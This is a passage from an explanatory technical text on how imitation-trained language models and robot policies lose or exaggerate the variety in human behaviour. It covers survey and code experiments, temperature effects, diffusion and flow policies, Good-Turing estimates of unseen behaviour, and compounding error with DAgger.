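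In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of 14 language models. The models sharply concentrated next-token probability on a few valid options, followed by a long tail that mixed valid and invalid tokens. Higher temperatures moved much of the probability to invalid output before they recovered the rarer valid options. In one example of this concentration, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Their measure treats an equal spread over all valid answers as ideal, which suits random digits but not replies that people send at unequal rates.

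Even untruncated sampling at temperature 1 may not reproduce the variety of the training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, model families whose training text is public. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared its next two to four tokens with those in the passage. Their measure estimates the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after allowing for variety in the openings. For OLMo it was 339 in the training data and 297 in the model's output, a loss of 12 per cent. Pythia and GPT-Neo each lost about 8 per cent. When the models always chose the most likely token, they lost 31 to 35 per cent.

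These results are consistent with the derivation, because no real model reaches the minimum of the loss. They show that base models can fall short of it by producing too little variety, at least over a few tokens and by this measure. The experiment doesn't identify which condition failed.

### Why the error can go either way

Skobelev and colleagues asked whether falling short of the minimum always makes a model less varied. They imagined training the same model many times on different samples of data. Let b(a) be the bias for reply a, meaning the model's average probability for it minus the human share. Then the average gap between the model's collision probability and the human one is

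E[C(q)] − C(p) = Σ Var q(a) + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) · b(a)

This follows from expanding the squares in the collision probability. The first term is the variance between training runs and the second is the squared bias. Neither can be negative, so both push towards mode collapse. The third is the alignment term. It is positive when the model gives too much probability to replies that are already common, and negative when it gives them too little. If it is negative enough to outweigh the other two, the model is over-dispersed.

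Three simple models for the late-colleague example illustrate the terms. The first copies the shares in the ten replies it happened to see. The second started by sending every reply equally often and the third by always sending A, and both have moved halfway from there to the human shares.

| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision probability | Ratio to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
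| Copies ten recorded replies | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 0.429 | 1.17 |
| Halfway from equal shares | 0 | 0.029 | −0.115 | 0.279 | 0.76 |
| Halfway from always A | 0 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.591 | 1.62 |

The first model is unbiased, since its shares are right on average over many samples. It still repeats itself too often, because any ten replies will overrepresent some options and underrepresent or omit others.

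The square-root bound mentioned earlier limits the size of the gap in either direction:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The collision probability depends on pairs of independent replies, so it can't differ between people and the model by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. That distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The KL divergence for pairs is twice that for single replies, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for single replies.

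If the KL divergence in the example were 0.01, the model's collision probability would be within 0.1 of the human value of 0.365, and its effective number would be between 2.2 and 3.8. At a KL divergence of 0.0001, the effective number would be between 2.67 and 2.82. The bound is often loose. For example, running the perfect copy at temperature 0.5 changes its collision probability by 0.169, while the bound allows a change of up to 0.366.

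The bound is usually too loose to be useful for long texts, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token gives a total of 1 after a hundred tokens, at which point the bound allows any collision probability. A model can therefore predict each token well and still produce essays that vary too much or too little.

### Invented languages, survey answers and programs

The first of three experiments used artificial languages, so the researchers knew the exact target distribution. In each language, the next token depended on the previous 16. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes, which let them measure all three terms.

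For one language, the models started from random parameters and began with far more variety than the target. The alignment term was negative at every sample size. With the least data (32,000 sequences), it outweighed the other two terms and the models were over-dispersed, but at most larger sizes they showed mode collapse. For the other language, the researchers first trained the models to concentrate on 32 common tokens, which gave them a collision probability about five times the target's. After training on 500 sequences, it was still about 4.5 times the target's. Most of that gap came from variance between runs, and the alignment term had already turned negative. The starting point therefore didn't determine the alignment term's later sign. In both languages, the models' variety approached the target's as the data grew.

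In the second experiment, Skobelev and colleagues took four small models already trained as assistants and fine-tuned them on individual respondents' answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and similar characteristics, asked one survey question and listed the options. The researchers calculated the model's collision probability from the probability it gave each option, then compared it with the chance that two respondents from the same demographic group gave the same answer. They used only groups in which at least 60 people had answered the question.

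The table gives the median ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one. A ratio of 1 matches the human level, and higher ratios mean less variety.

| Model | General Social Survey, before | World Values Survey, before | Election Studies, before | All three, after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
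| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

Three of the models started with clear mode collapse. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, the median for every model on every survey stayed within 10 per cent of the human level. On the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples come to about eight answers per question, and most combinations of question and demographic group had no example, so the models must have generalised from other groups and questions. They were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, without the altered losses that some researchers have designed to protect variety.

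The smaller Qwen model began at almost exactly the human level, but small amounts of fine-tuning data raised its median ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22, so it lost more than half of its effective number before recovering. The ratio rose less on the other two surveys, to 1.39 and 1.34. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred answers could end up with less variety than before. Fitting a small sample can have this effect through variance alone, but the researchers trained each survey model only once at each size, so they couldn't isolate the variance term.

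The comparison included some respondents whose answers the models had trained on, but the final medians were still between 1.01 and 1.05 for respondents left out of training. But the models had trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show how varied the models' answers would be on a new survey.

The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. The researchers compared the programs' structure, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem at temperature 1. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, with median ratios of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. Gemma 3's programs were much less varied than people's, at 1.64, and Gemma 2's were close to the human level, at 1.04. After fine-tuning on accepted human solutions,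 all four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00.

This is weaker evidence than the surveys. The human programs had all passed the contest's checks, whereas the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so some of their variety may have come from programs that didn't work. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5 per cent of the larger Qwen model's outputs met even that condition, partly because its default settings made it write out its reasoning first. Gemma 2 barely improved, moving from 1.04 to 0.97. The results do show that a model's variety can be above or below the human level before fine-tuning, and that the same model can have too little variety on one task and too much on another.

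### The right amount of variety, with the wrong answers

A model with a ratio of 1 can still answer differently from people, as the imaginary model with the human shares in reverse illustrated. This also happened with the survey models. Skobelev and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each model's answers and people's, which for a survey question is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. Before fine-tuning, the median distance was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey, so roughly a third or more of a model's answers to a typical question would have had to change. This was true even of the smaller Qwen model, whose variety was very close to people's.

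Fine-tuning on all the data reduced the median distances to between 0.057 and 0.109, so the models learned which answers people give as well as how much those answers vary. Part of the remaining distance is probably sampling noise. If 60 people answered the late colleague, the shares giving each answer would typically be about 0.08 away from those of the whole population.

Even a distance of zero would not show whether the model can track an individual's views, because it learned one demographic group's shares for one question at a time. As with the towns of fixed and mixed habits, the same shares could come from people who always hold the same view or from people who waver.

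### Why designers still want concentration

Developers often sample at temperatures below 1, which reduces the variety that likelihood training can preserve. This makes sense when some answers are better than others, because a lower temperature, like a majority vote among annotators, can remove many of the mistakes that a model that copies people faithfully would reproduce.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it learned from. They assumed that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given prompt. The model with the lowest cross-entropy then averages the experts' probabilities. At temperature 1, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them.

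Lower temperatures change this. Suppose two chess players face the same position. Each finds the right move 40 per cent of the time, but otherwise one makes blunder X and the other makes blunder Y. A model that averages the two plays the right move 40 per cent of the time and each blunder 30 per cent. At temperature 1 it is no better than either player, but near temperature 0 it almost always plays the right move. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The comparison is slightly inexact, because if each player voted once for their most common move, neither would vote for the right one. The model finds the right move by averaging how often the players make each move.

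To test the theory, the researchers trained small language models on records of online chess games, each using only games by players up to a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero, but didn't surpass their players at temperature 1. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a small number of positions, as one would expect if a low temperature mostly prevents occasional blunders.

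A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, failed to surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data weren't varied enough. In common positions, the moves in the games it was trained on were more alike than those in the weaker players' games. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, pooling their moves won't remove those mistakes. Concentrating the output therefore helps only when the training data are varied.

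*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation in a more controlled setting, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

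People often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still outperform each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Most of the text on contract law would then come from lawyers, and most of the text on cryptography from cryptographers. A model that reproduced both faithfully would answer more questions correctly across the two fields than either group, even at temperature 1.

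Ranking responses makes sense for chess moves and factual answers, where one response is often better than the rest, but not for replies to a colleague who is running late. Changing the temperature affects both cases in the same way, because the effect depends only on how probable a response is. Lowering it makes a blunder that 5 per cent of players make and a polite reply that 5 per cent of people prefer less likely by the same factor, relative to the most common response.

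Long texts give designers another reason to concentrate a model's output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, which continued encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. If a model copied people perfectly, the entropy of its output would equal its cross-entropy on human text. Instead, the entropy of base models' output rose above that level as the text grew longer, and the text became less coherent. A model learns from text that people wrote, but it generates text by continuing its own output. One odd token makes the next one harder to predict, and the errors build up.

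This finding and the shortage of variety that Wu and Farnia found may both hold, because a model could be too uniform in its first few words and too erratic a page later. Wu and Farnia looked at continuations of only two to four tokens, which are too short for errors to build up much, and they used a different measure.

Larger models did only slightly better on articles and stories. Cao and colleagues estimate that, at the rate typical of such text, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Lowering the temperature makes long texts more stable but raises the cross-entropy on human text, because the model gives too little probability to the rarer things people write. In the four-reply example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the replies from 1.14 to 0.81 but raises the cross-entropy from 1.14 to 1.28.

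Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided in theory. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it is likely to become, so it can avoid tokens that lead to incoherence without suppressing everything rare. The procedure depends on accurate estimates of that unpredictability, and it is impractical to run because it would need a separate predictor for every possible token at every position.

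## Imitating physical actions when several are right

A language model chooses among separate tokens, so it can divide its probability between two replies without producing anything in between. Steering angles and arm positions are continuous, so a control system that outputs a single value can produce a movement between two good ones.

Suppose a delivery robot learns from people who steered it past a pillar in the middle of a corridor. Seventy per cent of them steered it one metre to the right of the centre line (+1) and 30 per cent steered it one metre to the left (−1). The robot hits the pillar if it passes less than half a metre from the centre line.

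### How squared error steers into the pillar

A regression policy gives one action for each situation, and developers often train it with squared error. If the policy steers to position m, its average loss is

L(m) = 0.7 (1 − m)² + 0.3 (−1 − m)² = (m − 0.4)² + 0.84

The 0.84 is the variance of people's positions, which doesn't depend on m. The other term is zero at m = 0.4, the average position, so training steers the robot into the pillar. Always passing on the right has a loss of 1.2 and always passing on the left 2.8, although both are safe. More demonstrations in the same proportions wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

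Absolute error, which doesn't square the distance, is smallest at the median. The robot would then always pass on the right, which is safe, but it would never do what 30 per cent of people did. If people were evenly split, every path between the two routes would have the same loss, including those that hit the pillar.

This problem comes from the shape of the model's distribution, not from likelihood training. Minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy for a model that can only represent a bell curve of fixed width, and a single bell curve can't peak at both −1 and +1. If the model could also adjust the width, the curve would widen to cover both routes, but about 38 per cent of sampled paths would hit the pillar.

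### Policies that can represent both routes

A mixture policy outputs several bell curves and a weight for each:

q(a) = Σ w_k · N(a; μ_k, σ_k²)

For the corridor, the software could learn a narrow curve at +1 with weight 0.7 and another at −1 with weight 0.3. To act, it picks a curve with probability equal to its weight, then samples an action from that curve. The developer has to decide in advance how many curves to allow.

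Latent-variable policies add a hidden code that can represent the choice of route. In the usual version, a conditional variational autoencoder, an encoder network takes the situation and the demonstrated action and produces a code. A decoder learns to reproduce the action from the situation and the code. When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the software draws a code at random from a fixed or learned distribution called the prior. Training penalises codes that stray from the prior, because the decoder would otherwise receive unfamiliar codes in use.

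Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. To train a flow policy, the software blends a demonstrated action a with noise z:

x = t · a + (1 − t) · z

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action). The network takes x, t and the situation as input and learns to predict the direction a − z. To act, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Diffusion policies work similarly, with a network that learns to remove noise from actions.

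The network still learns by squared error, so it still predicts averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current x. Suppose x is −0.3 halfway through. Given the shares of the two routes and bell-curve noise, there is a 59 per cent chance that it came from a demonstration on the left. If x is still −0.3 when t reaches 0.8, that chance is over 99.9 per cent, and the average is almost exactly −1. Different starting noise therefore leads to different sides of the pillar, and a perfectly trained flow would go left 30 per cent of the time.

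### Measuring variety in human demonstrations

Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, tested which of these methods preserve the variety in people's behaviour in practice. They built D3IL, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. In one task, Avoiding, the arm has to reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles. There are 24 possible routes, and people demonstrated each one four times with a game controller.

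Their measure, behaviour entropy, depends on how often a policy π shows each behaviour β out of the set B:

H = −Σ π(β) · log π(β), with the number of behaviours in B as the base of the logarithm

Behaviour entropy is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it uses every behaviour equally often. The researchers collected roughly equal numbers of demonstrations for each behaviour, so 1 also means that the policy's mix of behaviours matches the data. A policy could still score well by always going left from one starting position and always going right from another. The researchers therefore also calculated the entropy for each starting position and called the average conditional behaviour entropy.

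The table shows results for Avoiding and for Pushing, where the arm has four ways to push two blocks into two target zones. All four policies use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The clustering policy, which is related to the mixture, chooses a group of similar actions and then refines the choice.

| Policy | Avoiding, success | Avoiding, entropy | Pushing, success | Pushing, entropy |
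|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 83% | 0 | 86% | 0 |
| Latent-variable | 85% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Clustering | 75% | 0.84 | 72% | 0.79 |
| Diffusion | 90% | 0.86 | 92% | 0.86 |

In Avoiding, a policy that used about 15 of the 24 routes equally often would have an entropy of 0.86, and one that used only two equally often would have an entropy of 0.22. The diffusion policy kept most of the variety and succeeded about as often as any other. The latent-variable policy had the highest success rate in Pushing but almost no variety. On harder tasks, such as sorting six blocks from a list of their positions, every method in the benchmark almost always failed, so those results are weak evidence about variety.

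The regression policy avoided the obstacles more often than the pillar example would suggest. The average and standard deviation of its success rate over six training runs are consistent with five of the trained networks always succeeding and one always failing. A robot that checks its position as it moves can drift slightly to one side and then follow the demonstrations on that side. It then avoids crashing but doesn't reproduce the other routes.

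### Succeeding without capturing several routes

By the time D3IL appeared, many roboticists believed that diffusion and flow policies succeeded because they could represent several good actions. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this belief on 28 common benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They gave regression and flow policies the same networks, whereas earlier comparisons often used different ones. Regression then did about as well on most tasks. Flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful, mostly those that required precision, such as inserting one part into another.

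The researchers checked whether the flow policies themselves took more than one route. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can go round either side of it. At the position where both sides were equally good, every path they sampled from the policy went round the same side. In two other tasks, the sampled actions also formed a single cluster.

They then replaced the policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. A policy that used both sides of the pillar would then crash, because its average action would be near 0.4. Success fell only from 97 to 95 per cent in Push-T, from 99 to 97 per cent in a kitchen task, and from 80 to 76 per cent in Tool-Hang, one of the precision tasks.

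Finally, Pan and colleagues retrained both kinds of policy on Tool-Hang demonstrations from a flow policy that always took the same action in the same situation. If flow policies succeeded only by capturing people's different choices, their advantage should have vanished. It shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). Pan and colleagues reasonably conclude that several routes being right can't explain the whole advantage, but more than half of it disappeared. They allow that the human data may contain some hidden variety. The new demonstrations may also have differed from people's in other ways.

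To find out what else could explain the advantage, they built a regression policy that works in two steps. Its training loss is

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

where o is the observation, a the demonstrated action and z random noise. The last input tells the network which step it is on. The network first predicts the action from the observation alone. It also learns to recover the action from a slightly shrunken and noisy copy. In use, the software feeds 0.9 times the first prediction back into the network for a second attempt, without any noise.

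This policy takes the same action every time it receives the same observation, yet it roughly matched the flow policies. On the hardest of four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 for flow and 78 for ordinary regression. Adding only the noise to regression didn't improve it, and adding only the second step made it worse. The two-step and flow policies also produced more plausible actions in slightly unfamiliar situations, where small errors can build up over a sequence of actions, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

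The pillar example shows how such a policy can succeed without reproducing what people do. With perfect training, the first step would propose 0.4 and the second would receive 0.36. Training inputs cluster tightly around 0.9 for the right-hand route and −0.9 for the left, so 0.36 is far more likely to belong to the right-hand route. The second step would therefore correct it to almost exactly +1, and the robot would pass safely on the right every time. Its effective number would be 1, compared with 1.7 for people, but success rates can't be used to tell it apart from a robot that goes left 30 per cent of the time. If people were evenly split, both steps would give 0 and the robot would crash. A real network would also have been trained on few inputs like 0.36.

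Pan and colleagues also compared variety directly by counting the different orders in which policies completed the kitchen tasks over 1,000 runs. Regression and flow policies showed similar variety. But the regression policy had only one action for each observation, so its variety came from differences between the observations. Conditional behaviour entropy is meant to detect such cases, which resemble the town where every resident has a fixed habit.

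Many robots need only one reliable route. But a robot that has learned to go left or right can still get past when the right is blocked, and software that searches among a policy's suggestions needs those suggestions to differ.

### How policies lose a route

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, studied tasks where the same observation leads to different actions. In the simplest, a simulated agent can go round obstacles in two ways. The policy gets one image at the start and plans the whole path from it, so it can't drift to one side and then correct itself. A policy trained by regression never succeeded. A diffusion policy succeeded every time and used both routes almost equally, and most of the latent-variable policies also did well.

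Latent-variable policies can lose a route through the penalty that keeps codes close to the prior. To distinguish two equally common routes, the code has to carry log 2, or about 0.69, units of information about the action. The penalty is at least β times that information, where β is a weight the developer chooses. Training can always avoid the penalty by ignoring the code, at the cost of a fixed loss C from reproducing the actions badly. A policy that keeps the information is worthwhile only if its total loss is below C, so

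information in the code ≤ C / β

The experiments followed this pattern. At β = 0.01, the code carried 0.69 units and the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. At 0.31, the code carried 0.11 units and success fell to 17 per cent. From 0.62 upwards, it carried nothing and the policy always failed. In a task with four routes, the code was already empty at 0.04. ACT, a widely used latent-variable policy, has a default β of 10, which Datres and colleagues think is likely to produce a single route. The safe range depends on the task and the scale of the loss, so their thresholds don't transfer directly. Still, a strong penalty would explain why the latent-variable policy in D3IL, which was based on ACT, had so little variety.

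Developers can instead require only that the codes for all demonstrations, taken together, resemble the prior. Each route can then keep its own region of codes, but the prior may miss those regions. With one such method, codes made from demonstrations led to valid paths 72 per cent of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 57 per cent for codes drawn from the prior.

Diffusion and flow policies have no such code, but they must turn continuous noise into separate routes. If the network is smooth, similar noise leads to similar actions, so some noise must produce actions that fall between the routes. In the corridor, the safe regions are one metre apart. Suppose both routes are equally common and the action can change by at most L metres for each unit of change in the noise. Then the robot must hit the pillar at least 38 per cent of the time if L is 1, 4 per cent if L is 10 and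 0.4 per cent if L is 100. The policy can reduce collisions by making its actions change more sharply with the noise or by rarely using one of the routes. Datres and colleagues prove a general limit on how many well-separated routes a smooth policy can use, and warn that common techniques for making networks smoother may cause mode collapse.

The researchers' tasks with 16 routes show that too smooth a network produces invalid paths when it covers many routes. The flow policy used nearly all the routes but succeeded less than half the time. When they gradually changed the noise from a value that produced one route to a value that produced another, about half of the intermediate paths were invalid.

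They also tested a surgical robot on a model abdomen, where it had to grasp bowel tissue on either side of a sensitive area. They recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. A policy trained by regression aimed between the two sides and failed in all 20 trials. One latent-variable policy learned to use only one side and succeeded in 85 per cent of its trials. To succeed at this task, a policy therefore has to avoid averaging the two options, but it doesn't need to keep both.

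These failures are compatible with Pan and colleagues' findings, because most standard benchmarks contain few real choices. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct actions people took from nearly the same position. The average was between 1.0 and 1.25 for the five simulated benchmarks they examined, including Push-T and LIBERO. For tissue grasping, which had two true strategies, the average was 1.5 over the next ten actions and 2.3 over the next thirty.

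### One recorded action for each situation

Demonstration data can show far fewer choices than the demonstrators had. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trace this to how researchers record demonstrations. A demonstrator completes a task, and the researchers pair each observation with the actions that followed. Camera images and joint positions almost never repeat exactly, so each observation comes with only one action, and the recording doesn't show what else the demonstrator could have done.

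A thousand recordings of people passing the pillar could then have two explanations. People may choose a side freely, or they may always go left in one exact arrangement of light and shadow and right in another. A large enough network, even a diffusion policy, can learn the second explanation by memorising which action goes with which picture. It will fit the data perfectly but offer only one route for each picture.

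Chew Chia and colleagues tested this with an artificial task that had four equally common kinds of valid action. They trained three diffusion policies on 1,000 examples each. The first policy's data had 1,000 observations with one action each, the second's had 100 observations with ten actions each, and the third's had ten observations with 100 actions each. All three policies memorised their data. The first policy used only one of the four kinds of action at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of ten revealed hardly any other kinds. The third policy used all four about equally.

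The advantage disappeared with 100,000 examples. The policy with one action per observation then matched the others, because it generalised from similar observations instead of memorising. The survey models of Skobelev and colleagues needed far fewer examples, but a person's age, sex and education vary far less than camera images do.

The researchers' remedy, called vine sampling, is to record ten separate actions by the demonstrator from exactly the same state, at randomly chosen moments, resetting the simulator where necessary. They tested it on a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck, with a planning program as the demonstrator because it could choose boxes and grasps at random. The standard and new datasets each had 370,000 examples. In one unfamiliar situation with four possible grasps, ten samples from the new policy covered three of them, while ten from the standard policy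 all approached the same one.

Across the test situations, the distribution of the new policy's actions was also closer to the demonstrator's. When software simulated ten suggested actions from each policy and chose the best to carry out, the new policy unloaded trucks faster and more reliably than the standard policy. The standard policy still performed worse when it was given 100 suggestions. Adding noise to the standard policy's reading of the scene made its actions as spread out as the demonstrator's, but the robot worked less efficiently because the random variations didn't match choices the demonstrator would have made.

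Collecting the new data took about 30 times as much computing, and the method requires a demonstrator who can start again from the same state, which a planning program can do easily. A person facing the same pillar ten times in a row might vary the route on purpose or repeat it out of habit. Even if the person did neither, the routes would show only how much that person varies. The robot would need demonstrations from other people to learn that they prefer the left.

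## Behaviour missing from the data and behaviour in new situations

Recording more people brings in more of what people do, but some behaviour will still be missing. If one person in 1,000 behaves in a certain way and a developer records 1,000 people at random, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

Suppose one person in 1,000 shows a certain behaviour, and a developer collects data from 1,000 people chosen at random. Such datasets contain one example of the behaviour on average, but more than a third of them contain none. The developer would need data from about 3,000 people to reduce the chance of missing the behaviour to 5 per cent.

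One missing behaviour may not matter much, but rare behaviours can add up. Suppose there are 200 unusual replies to a late colleague, each used by one person in 1,000. Together these make up 20 per cent of all replies. A dataset of 1,000 replies would miss about 74 of the 200, which account for about 7 per cent of all replies.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A developer who has no list of the unusual replies can still estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method, now known as the Good–Turing estimate, while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

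share of behaviour not yet seen ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of examples

To see why this works, take a behaviour with probability p. The chance that it turns up exactly once in n examples is n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p · (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the behaviour's share multiplied by the chance that n − 1 examples miss it. Adding this up over all behaviours gives the expected share that n − 1 examples would miss, and one more example hardly changes that share. In the example, about 74 of the unusual replies should turn up exactly once, and 74 divided by 1,000 is about 7 per cent, the correct share.

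The estimate gives the total probability of the missing replies, but not which replies they are. A language model could match that total and still assign all of it to nonsense. To assign it to replies people would write, the model has to generalise from what people wrote in similar situations.

The developer also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Almost every essay in a collection occurs only once, so the estimate correctly predicts that the next essay will be new. It becomes informative only after somebody sorts the essays into kinds. The examples must also be independent. If one person wrote 500 of the 1,000 replies, her habits would recur, so few replies would appear only once and the estimate would be too low.

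### Who gets recorded and what gets filtered out

Good–Turing can only estimate the behaviour of people who had a chance of being recorded. On many websites a small minority of users write most of the text, and some people write almost nothing in public. Suppose the people who send "Take your time" (D) are a tenth as likely as others to have their messages recorded, perhaps because their employers keep messages private. D then makes up 0.5 per cent of the dataset instead of 5 per cent. Collecting ten times as many messages in the same way won't change this, and a model that minimises cross-entropy will closely match the 0.5 per cent in the dataset instead of the true 5 per cent.

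If the developer knows how likely each group was to be recorded, she can correct the shares by counting every D reply ten times. But 1,000 messages would contain only about five D replies, so the corrected share would depend heavily on chance. Weighting also cannot recover a group that never appears in the data.

Filtering changes the shares again. A filter for polished text may remove dialect, and a filter against offensive words may remove people's complaints about being insulted. Filtering can also make data too varied. Developers often delete duplicates, and if they kept one copy of each distinct reply, A, B, C and D would become equally common and the effective number would rise from 2.7 to 4. In practice, they usually delete duplicate documents or long passages, so repeated short replies inside longer conversations mostly survive.

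### Many rules fit the same examples

Even a dataset without gaps in its replies can't cover every situation. Suppose the developer describes each message by three yes-or-no features: whether the sender is senior, whether the delay is short and whether other people are waiting. That makes eight situations. If her data cover whether D is acceptable in only five of them, D could be acceptable or unacceptable in each of the other three, so eight different rules fit the data perfectly. With ten features there are 1,024 situations, and almost 17 million rules still fit after she has covered 1,000 of them.

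Rules that give the same outputs on the recorded cases have the same training loss, even if they differ in other cases. The model's behaviour in those other cases depends on its design, its starting point and the training procedure, which tend to favour some patterns over others.

People extend a norm to new cases partly by thinking about its purpose. "Take your time" is meant to relieve pressure, so most people would see that it is a bad reply to a surgeon who is late for an emergency operation. A model that has learned only that colleagues accept the reply might send it. But language models are also trained on a great deal of text about why people find things rude or kind, which narrows down the rules they could plausibly learn from the examples.

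Two people can agree about every recorded case and disagree about the next one because they had different reasons for their earlier answers. Human behaviour in a new situation may therefore be more varied than the data suggest, while a model that has learned one rule gives one answer. A developer could train several models from different starting points and look for cases where their answers differ. This would show where the data do not determine the answer, but the differences would come from accidents of training, so there is no reason to expect the models' answers to split in the same proportions as people's.

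### When situations, people or norms change

The examples in a dataset depend on three things:

P(situation) × P(person, given the situation) × P(response, given the person and the situation)

Distribution shift means that at least one of them differs between training and use.

A change in how often situations occur does little harm if the model has learned how people respond in each one. Problems arise in situations that were rare or absent in training. In an unfamiliar situation, for instance, the standard box-unloading policy of Chew Chia and colleagues still produced one of the four possible grasps but no longer produced the other three.

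A change in the mix of people can make a model wrong even in familiar situations. Suppose 20 per cent of younger employees and 60 per cent of older ones reply "Thanks for letting me know" (B). If three quarters of the people in the training data are young, B makes up 30 per cent of the replies. In an office where three quarters are older, the true share is 50 per cent, although nobody's habits have changed. A model that is given the employee's age can adjust, but one that isn't will keep sending B 30 per cent of the time. Annotation has the same problem. Young adults tend to rate more comments as toxic, so a filter trained on their ratings would be too strict for an older public.

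Norms also change over time. In US opinion polls, about a quarter of adults supported legal same-sex marriage in the mid-1990s, and about 70 per cent did by the early 2020s. Part of the rise came from younger people replacing older ones. A model trained on equal amounts of text from both periods might learn that support is about 48 per cent, which was true in neither period. It would also make opinion look more divided than it was in either period. The effective number of answers was 1.6 in the earlier period and 1.7 in the later one, but it is 2.0 in the pooled data. A model that learns the date of each text can keep the periods apart, provided it can also identify which period a prompt refers to.

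### How errors grow over a sequence of actions

A system that acts repeatedly creates its own distribution shift, because each action affects the situation it meets next. A robot that drifts off its route may see things that no demonstrator saw, which makes its next action more likely to be wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

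Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. In the demonstrator's situations, the policy picks a different action with probability ε_t at step t, and the average over all steps is ε. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the demonstrator would have been, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. In the worst case the policy never recovers and pays the full cost at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Therefore

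extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T²ε

The table assumes one mistake per 1,000 steps and counts the expected number of wrong steps.

| Steps in the task | Every mistake affects one step | No recovery after the first mistake | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a policy doesn't recover from its mistakes, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. The growth slows in very long tasks because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

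Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that quadratic growth occurs in some tasks, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. At the same error rate, his formula gives 4.7 wrong items out of 100.

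### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting data in the situations that the policy gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the policy and records the situations the policy reaches, and the demonstrator says what she would have done in each one. The algorithm adds her answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the demonstrator can take control some of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

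With enough rounds and data, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about

u · T · ε

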